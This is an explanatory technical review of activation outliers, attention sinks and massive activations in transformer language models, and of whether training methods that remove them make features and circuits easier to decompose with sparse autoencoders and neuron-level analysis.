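# Whether outlier-free transformers are easier to decompose into features and circuits

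## What are activation outliers, and when is a transformer free of them?

An activation outlier is a number inside a running neural network that is far larger than the numbers around it. Most transformers, the type of network behind current language models, develop outliers during training. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined roughly 40,000 values at one layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B and found a median magnitude of 0.2 and a maximum of 2,622. Engineers try to prevent outliers because they make it hard to run a model in efficient, low-precision arithmetic. Outliers also interfere with many methods for working out what a network computes, so a network trained without them might be easier to decompose.

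### The network and the tools for reading it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of *d* numbers for each one, called the residual stream, with *d* in the hundreds or thousands. Each transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block computes an update from the vector and adds it back, so a large value stays in the stream until a later block adds its opposite.

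Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head compares the current token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of that token and the earlier ones, giving each a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head returns the weighted average of the tokens' "value" vectors. The feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each token separately. It maps the token's vector to a wider layer of hidden units called MLP neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back.

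Normalization layers keep the inputs to these blocks at a steady scale. A common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by √*d*. Most current language models apply it before each block, a design called pre-norm, so the update is *h* ← *h* + F(RMSNorm(*h*)). The block receives a vector of fixed length, but values in the stream can be any size.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. The field's basic unit is the feature, a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input, such as "this text is French". Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and because of it a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

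A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, write it in three steps:

- encoder: *z*_pre = W_enc(*x* − *b*) + *b*_enc
- sparsity rule: *z* = σ(*z*_pre)
- decoder: *x̂* = W_decᵀ*z* + *b*

Here *x* is the activation vector, *b* is a learned offset, and *z* has many more entries than *x*. The rule σ makes most entries of *z* zero. One version applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and adds a training penalty on large entries. Another version, TopK, keeps only the *k* largest positive entries. Each entry of *z* has its own decoder direction, which ideally corresponds to one feature. An entry that never activates is called a dead feature.

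A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a known property, such as whether a word is a noun. A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour of the model.

None of this explains why single coordinates of the residual stream would stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that every block reads and writes the stream through arbitrary linear maps, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the network's function unchanged. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the network nevertheless treats as special. Outliers that sit in the same few coordinates on every prompt are evidence of one, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that Adam, the standard training algorithm, causes it.

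### Three kinds of outlier

The word "outlier" covers different patterns, and the same correction affects them differently. The made-up values below show four coordinates of a residual stream over six tokens.

| Token | Ordinary | Constant offset | Heavy tails | Massive activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 50.3 | 0.3 | 2,400.0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | 49.6 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 50.8 | 14.0 | −0.6 |
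| 4 | −0.2 | 49.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 50.1 | −12.5 | −0.4 |
| 6 | −0.8 | 49.3 | −1.7 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0 | 50 | 0 | 400 |

Subtracting each coordinate's mean removes the constant offset, so that coordinate now runs from −0.7 to 0.8, like an ordinary one. The heavy-tailed coordinate does not change, since its mean was already zero. The massive activation drops only to 2,000, while the other five tokens shift to about −400. In a longer text with one such token in a thousand, the mean is 2.4, so subtracting it barely changes the ordinary tokens or the extreme value.

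Constant offsets occur in real models. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) describes a GPT-2 residual stream that is close to Gaussian except for a few coordinates that keep their large values across tokens and blocks. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of such offsets as γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, the length of the mean activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If one coordinate stays near 1,000 and 1,023 others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, γ is about 31. It is about 15 for the protein-structure model AlphaFold3 but below 1 for GPT-2, possibly because GPT-2 has too few steady coordinates to raise it much.

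Sun and colleagues (2024) loosely define a massive activation as one whose magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, these activations occur in two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues also compared them with "outlier features", which an older definition describes as coordinates with magnitudes above 6 across many layers, tokens and texts. They found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which has massive activations.

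Common summary statistics can fail to distinguish these three patterns. Elhage and colleagues use kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. They compute it over the coordinates of each token's vector, then average over tokens. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher value suggests a privileged basis, but any of the three patterns can raise it. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) instead computes each coordinate's root-mean-square size over all inputs, then takes the kurtosis of those sizes. The root-mean-square size is about the same for a coordinate that is 76 on every token as for one that reaches 2,400 on one token in a thousand and is near zero otherwise.

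γ has the opposite blind spot. Take a 768-dimensional stream in which one coordinate hits 2,400 once in a thousand tokens and everything else has a standard deviation of 1. The mean is tiny, so γ comes to about 0.03 and signals no trouble at all. Yet that single coordinate accounts for 88% of the variance after centering. The first principal component (PC1), the direction along which centered activations vary most, would point almost straight along it. Real models are like this or worse: in the middle layers of ten language models, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found 70% to 99.9% of the variance along PC1, and they trace this to massive activations.

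### Attention sinks and why they come with massive activations

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a great deal of attention regardless of its meaning. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that keeping four initial tokens available as sinks is enough to restore a model's performance on streamed text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the most attention in 98% of heads.

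Attention sinks are usually explained as a result of softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to one. Even when nothing in the text is relevant, the head must attend to something, and attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero adds little to its output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation by showing that models of up to a billion parameters develop no sinks when softmax is replaced with sigmoid attention, which doesn't require the weights to sum to one.

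*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) extends the argument to outliers. To leave a token unchanged, a head must put nearly all of its attention weight on the harmless tokens, which requires a very large gap between the scores entering the softmax. Normalization shrinks large inputs before they reach the attention block, so the preceding feed-forward block has to output very large values to produce this gap. Because softmax never outputs exactly zero, training keeps making the outliers larger.

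*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these huge values arise and take effect in trained models. In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the fourth block writes the values and the 62nd cancels them. The first token triggers the write almost regardless of what it is, because it can attend only to itself and so always passes through the same fixed linear map. Pre-norm then applies RMSNorm to the input of each block, dividing the vector by a length that the huge values dominate. In the 768-dimensional example, the extreme coordinate becomes about 27.7 and an ordinary value of 1 becomes about 0.01, so the block's input retains almost nothing specific to the token. Every such token therefore yields nearly the same key, and heads can learn queries that match it. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters because they behave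 like constants of the model and carry almost no information about the text. The 2024 paper on massive activations had reached a similar view by changing the values directly. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA 2 7B destroyed the model's predictions, while setting them to their averages left its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, at 5.47.

The order of events inside standard models fits a causal chain from massive activation to sink. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, find that sinks emerge in the layer right after the one that creates the massive activations. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) puts the lead at two layers in GPT-2 and one in Pythia, with the two simultaneous in Llama. But the chain is a habit of one design. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch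 on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the recipe at a time:

| Variant | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| The same, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Bounded element-wise function in place of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
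| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

The second, third and fourth rows show sinks without the usual spikes, and the last shows giant spikes with few sinks. Perplexity barely changes, so at this scale neither phenomenon seems necessary for good prediction. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports another case in which the two separate: changing the gradient flow through attention values suppresses massive activations but leaves the sinks in place. Suppression is a matter of degree, however, and only one of the modified models in the table has a largest value under 100, the minimum in the 2024 definition of massive activations.

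### What "outlier-free" can mean

The term "outlier-free" comes from quantization, the practice of storing a model's numbers in few bits. An 8-bit format has 256 levels. If they must cover −2,400 to 2,400, neighbouring levels are almost 19 apart, and ordinary values near 1 round to zero. Bondarenko and colleagues changed attention during training to avoid this problem, not to aid interpretability, and named their code repository "outlier-free-transformers".

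For quantization it is enough that no single coordinate is large, and a change of axes can achieve that. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) rotates the residual stream of a trained model, adjusts the weights so that the output stays the same, and describes the result as free of outliers. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, such a rotation can spread a single value of 2,400 into 4,096 values of magnitude 37.5. The vector keeps its length, and PC1 rotates with the axes and keeps its share of the variance. For a method that works with directions, such as an SAE, the rotated model therefore has the same dominant direction as the original. Even for quantization, a model described as outlier-free may still have massive activations. *DFRot* (Xiang and Zhang, 2024) treats removing the two as separate goals, having found that rotation helps most tokens but does little for those with massive activations,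 and can make them worse.

A model can therefore have massive activations without heavy-tailed coordinates, or attention sinks without massive activations, so calling a model "outlier-free" is informative only if we specify which kind of outlier it lacks.

### Two expectations

There are good reasons to think that activations without outliers would be easier to decompose. A large constant term can obscure the part of the signal that depends on the input, and reconstructing a dominant direction can account for most of the reduction in an SAE's training loss. Much of the weight in attention maps goes to sinks and reflects no relation between words. He et al., who are motivated by quantization, remark that outliers could also matter for interpretability because interpretability research often focuses on individual neurons.

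The rival expectation is that outliers are a small nuisance. They occupy a few coordinates or a few tokens, and an analyst can subtract a mean or set one direction aside without changing the model. Superposition, which is the hard part, would remain. One result from Delisle and Tan supports this expectation. After they separate PC1 from the rest, only 44% to 68% of an SAE's features reappear when they retrain it from another random initialization. The range was much the same before the correction, so most of the instability must have some other source.

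Both expectations leave open what happens when a model is trained without outliers. Massive activations serve a function, and a model that cannot use them may perform that function another way. For example, the variant with the bounded function in the table above still singles out the first token, by means that do not depend on activation size. A better test is therefore to compare a model trained without a given kind of outlier to a standard model whose outliers the analyst has already corrected for. The first model should keep an advantage if cleaner training makes the features themselves easier to separate, but not if outliers only get in the way of the analysis.

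## How are outliers removed, and which kinds does each method remove?

Each training method removes some kinds of outlier and leaves others, so an outlier-free model for such a test has to be chosen carefully. Some methods change attention, some change the optimizer and the normalization layers, and a few add tokens or penalize large values directly. Nearly all of this work is meant to improve quantization, so the papers report the largest activation and the kurtosis far more often than anything about features.

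### Changing attention

If outliers arise because softmax can never give a token exactly zero weight, an attention rule without that limit should not need them. Bondarenko and colleagues tested two such rules in 2023. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly below zero and cuts off the negative part:

clipped_softmax(*x*) = clip((1 + *a*) · softmax(*x*) − *a*, 0, 1)

With *a* = 0.03, any attention weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A clipped weight also passes back no gradient, so training stops pushing the scores further apart. In BERT-base, a bidirectional model with 109 million parameters, the largest value at the attention output fell from 735 to 21.5 and the kurtosis from 3,076 to 80. Perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.39.

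The second rule keeps softmax and multiplies each head's output by a gate:

output = sigmoid(G(*x*)) ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√*d*_head)V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and G is a small learned layer that produces one number per head and token. A gate near zero suppresses the head's output, so the head doesn't need a sink. In OPT-125M, a small left-to-right language model, gating cut the largest activation from 340 to 8.7 and the kurtosis from 1,778 to 18.9, again with slightly better perplexity. Clipped softmax failed on the same model. It cut the largest activation to 63, but the kurtosis rose to 19,728 and perplexity worsened from 15.84 to 16.29. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for this result.

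In *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, Liao and Monz (2024) fine-tuned BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The version with clipped softmax averaged 68.1, against 81.7 for the standard version. It did worse because clipped softmax depends on the length of the text. Before clipping, the attention weights over *T* tokens sum to 1 + *a* − *aT*, which for *a* = 0.025 is 0.525 at 20 tokens and −2.175 at 128. Clipping raises these totals but does not make them equal. BERT was pretrained on texts of one fixed length, while the texts in GLUE vary in length. A left-to-right model has this problem even during pretraining, because the fifth token can attend to only five positions and the five-hundredth can attend to 500.

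Their fix adjusts *a* to the sequence length so that the sum stays constant. It raised the GLUE average to 73.8, which is still about eight points below standard softmax. On OPT-125M it brought perplexity back to 15.86, but the largest value was still 241. On the larger OPT-350M, the quantized model did worse than one with ordinary softmax. Later methods have mostly dropped clipping and relaxed the rule that attention weights sum to one.

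The simplest of these adds a 1 to the denominator:

softmax-1(*x*)ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ))

Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator of softmax, so when every score is very negative, every weight is close to zero. The 1 works like an extra token whose score is always zero and whose value vector is all zeros. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models with softmax-1 and with standard softmax. With softmax-1, heads attended most to the first token in 2% of cases, down from 53%. The largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 7,018 to 1,134 at the first token, but only from 1,015 to 968 at all other tokens. Softmax-1 thus removes the attention sinks and most of the massive activation, but not the outlier dimensions.

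Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, go a step further:

softpick(*x*)ᵢ = ReLU(exp(*x*ᵢ) − 1) / Σⱼ |exp(*x*ⱼ) − 1|

Softpick gives a token with a negative score zero weight but still counts it in the denominator. The weights can therefore sum to less than one, and the negative scores still receive a gradient. The comparison between Softpick and other attention variants used short training runs of 10,000 steps at 340 million parameters. The sink rate in the table is the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3.

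| Attention variant | Sink rate | Kurtosis | Largest magnitude | Attention weights exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | 6,453 | 271 | 0.2% |
| Rectified softmax (ReLU above and below the line) | 25.6% | 11,055 | 312 | 60.7% |
| Softmax-1 | 16.4% | 574 | 84 | 0.1% |
| Learned term in the denominator, as in GPT-OSS | 8.8% | 1,800 | 107 | 0.1% |
| Gated attention | 2.0% | 136 | 49 | 0.7% |
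| Softpick | 0.0% | 282 | 59 | 92.7% |

The rectified softmax row is the most informative because this method can produce exact zeros, yet it keeps most of the sinks and has larger outliers than plain softmax. Its nonzero weights still have to sum to one, so that constraint seems to matter more than softmax's inability to produce exact zeros, which the 2023 explanation stressed. The order of the other rows is less certain, because Kaul and colleagues found far fewer sinks with softmax-1 in their GPT-2 models, and Zuhri and colleagues did not benchmark these short runs.

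At 340 million parameters, Softpick's training loss ended within 0.004 of the softmax model's, and its kurtosis was 341 instead of 33,511. At 1.8 billion parameters, the sinks were still absent, but Softpick's loss was 0.12 higher than softmax's, and its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 68.6% instead of 72.7%. Both models used the same hyperparameters, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

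Gating has scaled better. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants, mainly in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any token. The best variant multiplies the attention output Y by a gate computed from the block's normalized input X:

Y′ = Y ⊙ sigmoid(XW)

With the gate, the average share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, whereas a control with twice as many added parameters and no gate reached only 5.964. Using a single gate per head added 1.6 million parameters and gave 5.792. The gate's position matters, since placing it on the keys gave 6.016, almost no improvement. The gate is one more nonlinearity for an analyst to account for, but it currently has the best record as a way to train a sink-free model.

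Gated attention does not remove outlier dimensions. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) inspected Qwen3-Next, a released model with gated attention. Its largest residual-stream value is 38.5 and it has no prominent massive activations, yet coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than the rest across tokens. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, has a learned term in the softmax denominator. Its text tokens have neither sinks nor massive activations, but it also still has outlier dimensions.

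### Changing the optimizer and the normalization layers

Adam may cause outlier dimensions because it scales each weight's update separately, which ties training to the coordinate axes. It divides a running average of the weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Kaul and colleagues tested this on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 that already had softmax-1. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 3.2 with plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no such scaling. The Gaussian value is 3. But gradient descent learned much more slowly, reaching a perplexity of 33.4 after eight times as many steps, compared with 26.6 for Adam.

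Their alternative, OrthoAdam, runs Adam in rotated coordinates:

1. Rotate the gradient with a fixed random orthogonal matrix: *ḡ* = Q*g*.
2. Compute Adam's update *s̄* from the running averages of *ḡ* and *ḡ*².
3. Rotate the update back: *s* = Qᵀ*s̄*.

OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 3.0 at a perplexity of 26.8, but only when combined with softmax-1 and a normalization layer with one learned scale for the whole vector. Without softmax-1 the kurtosis was 323, and with the usual separate scale for each coordinate it was 381. In a small Llama-style model, OrthoAdam alone barely changed the kurtosis at tokens after the first, from 170.0 to 169.5, and adding softmax-1 lowered it to 6.9. A 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 with the full combination had a kurtosis of about 3 at every position, compared with 1,657 at the first token and 352 elsewhere in the standard version. Its perplexity was 13.3, compared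 with 13.4 for the standard version.

He et al. reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Their Outlier Protected block removes the normalization layers and scales down what each block adds to the residual stream. They paired it with SOAP, an optimizer that also applies Adam's scaling in rotated coordinates. Quantizing an OPT-125M model built this way to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 14.71 to 14.87, compared with an increase from 16.00 to 63.4 for the standard block trained with Adam.

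*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scaled these ideas up to a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style model trained on one trillion tokens. The recipe has three parts. First, the Muon optimizer factors each gradient matrix as UΣVᵀ and applies UVᵀ, which gives every direction an equal step and doesn't scale weights individually. Second, the normalization layer is SSNorm(*x*) = *s* · *x*/‖*x*‖, where *s* is a single learned number. Third, one learned matrix after the embedding and another before the output layer spread any outliers from the embedding table over many coordinates. These are needed because the table is still trained with Adam, since Muon is slow there. After training, both matrices can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

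Shorter runs on 100 billion tokens show what each part contributes. Park and colleagues report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3:

| Configuration | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam on the embeddings | 1,575 |
| The same, plus embedding projections | 703 |
| Muon on all weights | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam on the embeddings, plus single-scale normalization | 67 |
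| Full recipe | 0.04 |

Changing the optimizer alone does little to remove outliers. Training entirely without Adam still gives an excess kurtosis of 361, so the per-coordinate scales in the normalization layers must also cause outliers themselves.

The full recipe leaves attention sinks in place. Park and colleagues found no activation more than six standard deviations from the mean, but many heads still attended mostly to the first tokens. In the model trained with Adam, a few very large query and key channels push the scores of ordinary tokens far below zero, while in the outlier-safe model, many channels of moderate size together create the gap in scores. Both produce a sink because softmax depends only on differences between scores. The recipe therefore removes large activations but keeps sinks, the reverse of softmax-1, which makes the model useful for separating the effects of the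 two.

The outlier-safe recipe probably makes the model slightly worse. After 100 billion tokens, the Adam model averaged 41.5 over ten benchmarks and the outlier-safe model averaged 41.4. After a trillion tokens, they averaged 45.9 and 44.4, before any quantization. There was only one run of each, but the outlier-safe model was behind on nine of the ten benchmarks.

A kurtosis near 3 means that no coordinate stands out, but a dominant direction may remain, as in a rotated model. In the 1.4-billion-parameter OrthoAdam model, the largest activation after the first token still averages 132. The largest entry in a Gaussian vector with about 2,000 coordinates is around 3.5 standard deviations from zero, so ordinary coordinates in that model must be around 38 in size. A large offset shared by every token and spread evenly over the coordinates would produce these numbers, and measuring γ would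 show whether there is one.

### Registers and penalties

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have outliers too. Bondarenko and colleagues found them mostly at uninformative patches such as background, and heads in the next layer concentrated their attention on the same patches. In a small vision transformer, gated attention reduced the largest value from 359 to 80, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.75% to 81.01%.

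Kaul and colleagues credit Darcet et al. (2024) with a different remedy, register tokens, which are extra learned input tokens that represent no part of the image. Attention heads can use them as sinks, and the network can keep its extreme values in them instead of in the image patches. Kaul and colleagues describe the 1 in softmax-1 as equivalent to a register whose key has a dot product of zero with every query. Unlike that 1, a real register has its own vector in the residual stream, so massive activations can sit in a known position that an analyst can leave out. Registers therefore remove the nuisance by relocating the outliers, which doesn't test whether the network can do without the mechanism behind them.

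*TWEO* (2026) penalizes extreme activations directly by adding a term to the training loss, which cuts the largest from over 10,000 to under 20 in both language and vision models. Models trained this way in 8-bit arithmetic perform about as well as a standard 16-bit baseline. A maximum of 20 is small enough for the hardware to handle, but it would still dominate a residual stream whose ordinary values are as small as LLaMA2-7B's.

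### Why simple removal can hurt

Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that outliers serve a useful function, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. Under RMSNorm, one large coordinate shrinks all the others. In a 768-dimensional stream whose ordinary values have size 1, raising one coordinate to 50 shrinks the others to 0.48 after normalization, and raising it to 100 shrinks them to 0.27. The network can therefore scale down the rest of a block's input by adjusting one coordinate. Attention sinks have a similar effect. When a sink with a near-zero value vector takes 90% of the attention weight, the contribution of all other tokens shrinks to a tenth of what it would be without the sink.

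On this account, the outlier itself should contribute little after it has had its effect, and the learned weights are consistent with this. RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale that is usually near 1, but in one of their models the scale for the outlier dimension, coordinate 304, drops as low as 0.004.

They then tested the account by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens:

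| Variant | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, activations clipped at 100 | – | diverged |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
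| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping substantially harms the standard model but does very little harm when attention has a gate. Most of the model's dependence on outliers therefore comes from attention, and the outlier dimensions add a small further benefit.

PreAffine puts a learned scale for each coordinate in front of the normalization:

PreAffine(*x*) = RMSNorm(λ₁ ⊙ *x*)

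Multiplying the residual stream by λ₁ before normalization can turn a moderate value into a large one. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model, λ₁ reaches 7.19 in one coordinate, and the scale after normalization is 0.06 in the same coordinate. The rescaling works as before, but part of the outlier has moved from the activations into the weights. An SAE on the residual stream would be trained on a cleaner signal, but the computation inside each block would still use an outlier.

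GatedNorm instead supplies the rescaling directly. It takes the normalized vector *y* and multiplies it by a gate that a small two-layer network computes from *y*:

*y*′ = sigmoid(W_up · swish(W_down · *y*)) ⊙ *y*

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU, and the inner layer can have as few as 16 units. With GatedNorm, the most extreme scale in the normalization layer is 0.73, so the network no longer has a coordinate that it first inflates and then suppresses. Running the 24.6-billion-parameter model in 4-bit arithmetic lowers its average benchmark score by about 2.8 points with PreAffine and about 1.2 with GatedNorm. GatedNorm also had the best average before quantization, 54.8 compared with 52.7 for gated attention alone.

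There is good evidence that networks use outliers for rescaling, but weaker evidence that they need to. The bounded function did not cause the damage shown in the table above when Sun and colleagues (2026) tested it, so that damage may come partly from the training recipe. Qiu and colleagues concede that they do not know why rescaling helps. The OrthoAdam and outlier-safe models train well with no gates and no outlier dimensions. They may not need the rescaling, or they may achieve it with a large component spread over many coordinates, since RMSNorm's scaling depends only on the vector's length. These two possibilities have opposite implications for an SAE, and measuring the dominant direction in these models would distinguish them.

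The table below sorts the methods by what they remove. "Off the axes" means no single coordinate stands out any more, though a dominant direction might remain. A question mark means there is no known measurement. If a source gives only the largest value over all tokens, the table counts that value under massive activations.

| Method | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
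| Clipped softmax | ? | Reduced | ? |
| Softmax-1 | Removed in GPT-2, reduced in a Llama-style model | Reduced | Remain |
| Softpick | Removed | Reduced | ? |
| Gated attention | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Remain |
| OrthoAdam alone | Remain | Reduced in GPT-2, unchanged in Llama | Reduced in GPT-2, unchanged in Llama |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 and single-scale normalization | Removed | Removed | Off the axes |
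| Outlier Protected block with SOAP | ? | ? | Reduced |
| Outlier-Safe Pre-Training | Remain | Removed | Off the axes |
| Register tokens | Moved to the registers | Moved to the registers | ? |
| *TWEO* loss term | ? | Reduced to below 20 | ? |
| Gated attention with PreAffine | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Moved into weights |
| Gated attention with GatedNorm | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Mostly replaced by a gate |

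## Are individual neurons still readable when no residual coordinate is special?

OrthoAdam, with its companion changes, and Outlier-Safe Pre-Training both produce models in which no residual-stream coordinate stands out. This need not make individual MLP neurons harder to read, because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately and so fixes the neurons' axes, whatever happens to the axes of the residual stream. Nobody seems to have measured whether training without outliers makes these neurons easier or harder to read.

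### What a rotation changes

Take a trained pre-norm model and write one of its feed-forward blocks as

F(*x*) = W_out σ(W_in RMSNorm(*x*))

Here W_in maps the stream to the hidden units, σ is the nonlinearity, and W_out maps the result back. The following steps rotate the stream without changing what the model computes:

1. Fold the normalization gains into the weights. Multiplying a column of W_in by the learned gain of the matching coordinate has the same effect as the gain itself, so every gain can become 1.
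2. Pick any orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates (and perhaps reflects) vectors but keeps their lengths. Multiply every token embedding by Q, so that the stream holds Q*x* in place of *x*.
3. Replace each matrix that reads the stream, such as W_in, with W_inQᵀ, and each matrix that writes to it, such as W_out, with QW_out. The attention matrices and the output layer get the same treatment.
4. Check the result. Since Q keeps lengths, RMSNorm(Q*x*) = Q RMSNorm(*x*). The hidden units receive W_inQᵀQ RMSNorm(*x*), which is W_in RMSNorm(*x*), exactly as before. The block then adds QF(*x*) to Q*x*, and the sum is the old stream, rotated.

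*SliceGPT* (2024) states this as a theorem, and Ashkboos and colleagues rely on it when they rotate models for quantization. LayerNorm, the older normalization, needs one more step because it also subtracts the average over coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) handles this by writing the subtraction as a matrix, M = I − **11**ᵀ/*d*, and absorbing it into the neighbouring linear layers, which leaves RMSNorm.

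The same trick fails inside the MLP. If two ReLU units receive 1 and −1, they output 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs clockwise by 45 degrees gives 0 and −1.41, which ReLU turns into two zeros, and no later rotation can recover the 1. Reordering the units is harmless because it doesn't mix them. The architecture therefore privileges the neuron basis, while almost nothing in it privileges the residual basis. Rotating the residual stream makes each residual coordinate a mixture of all the old ones but leaves every MLP neuron's activation unchanged on every input.

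### Why trained models have special coordinates anyway

If the architecture has no preferred residual axes, something in training must create them. Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates, where 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer reached magnitudes above 6.

Their kurtosis test checks whether activations look as they would if the axes were arbitrary. In that case, each feature would point in a random direction. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are distributed almost like independent Gaussian samples, and so are those of a sum of such directions, so the coordinates of an activation vector should have a kurtosis of 3. The model's activations were far above that, and fell to almost exactly 3 when the team applied a random rotation. A high kurtosis is therefore evidence of a privileged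 basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out, since features that are themselves Gaussian would also produce it.

LayerNorm was the first suspected cause of the heavy tails, because it subtracts the mean and applies a separate gain to each coordinate. A model trained without either operation performed as well as the original, and its tails were if anything heavier. Rounding error was the second suspected cause, since low-precision arithmetic might be more accurate when large and small quantities are in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model barely changed its loss of about 3.02 nats.

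The most informative experiment trained models with the rotations built in. In one model, every block read from and wrote to the residual stream through the same fixed random rotation. In another, each read and write had its own rotation. Both models trained as well as the baseline, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the shared-rotation model, the heavy tails reappeared when the activations were rotated back into the axes that the blocks compute in. With independent rotations, only slight tails remained in those axes. So the special coordinates follow the axes in which the weights are stored, and they grow large only when many layers share those axes. This fits the team's suspicion that Adam is the cause, though they did not claim to have proved it.

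Adam's steps depend on the choice of axes. If two weights have the gradient (1, 0.01), Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it moves both weights equally, along (1, 1). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.71, −0.70) and Adam moves along (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. Gradient descent moves along (1, 0.01) in both cases. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is rotation-equivariant, meaning that it has this consistency.

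Changing the optimizer directly tests whether Adam causes the outliers. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, Adam drives the excess kurtosis of the residual stream above 100. SGD with momentum keeps it near zero throughout training and reaches the same final loss, but takes about 16 times as many steps. This shows that Adam causes the high kurtosis in this very small model, and the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 comparison by Kaul and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

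Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, observed the effect at the first update. Attention scores depend on the query and key weights only through their product, so applying the same rotation to both within a head leaves the scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition, with the same data in the same order. The models in each pair started out identical except for such a rotation. Under Adam, their outputs diverged at step 1, by four orders of magnitude more than rounding-sized noise could explain, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. Under SGD, they did not diverge. This experiment concerns coordinates inside attention heads, not the residual stream, but the mechanism is the same.

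Park and colleagues still had outliers when they replaced Adam everywhere but kept the per-coordinate gains, so Adam is not the only possible cause. Elhage and colleagues found that removing the gains had no effect while Adam was in use. The two results are compatible if either Adam or the gains can cause outliers alone.

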